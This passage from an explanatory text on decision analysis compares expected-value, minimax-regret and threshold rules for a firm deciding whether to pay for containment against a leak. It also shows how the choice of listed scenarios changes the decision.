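If the firm gives these values probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average U is 2.1%. Containment then saves about $30,000 a year on average and isn't worth buying. The minimax regret rule leads to the opposite decision. Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the situation that turns out to be real, and the rule is to pick the option with the smallest maximum regret. The firm's maximum regret is $168,000 without containment (when U is 15%) and $50,000 with it (when U is zero), so under this rule the firm buys containment.

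A firm that only wanted to keep the chance of a leak below 12% in all three situations would also buy containment. If U were 15%, the chance would be 17.8% without containment and 10.6% with it.

This advice doesn't require a probability for the worst case, but someone still has to decide whether to list that case. If the firm dropped the 15% column as far-fetched, it would reject containment under minimax regret. If it added a column for 50%, it would accept a much more expensive version under the same rule. Under the probabilistic ranking, the firm would buy containment at $50,000 if the firm raised its probability for the worst case from 10% to about 19% and lowered the probability that U is zero by the same amount. People who disagree about the purchase can argue about whether 19% is reasonable more easily than about whether to include a column.
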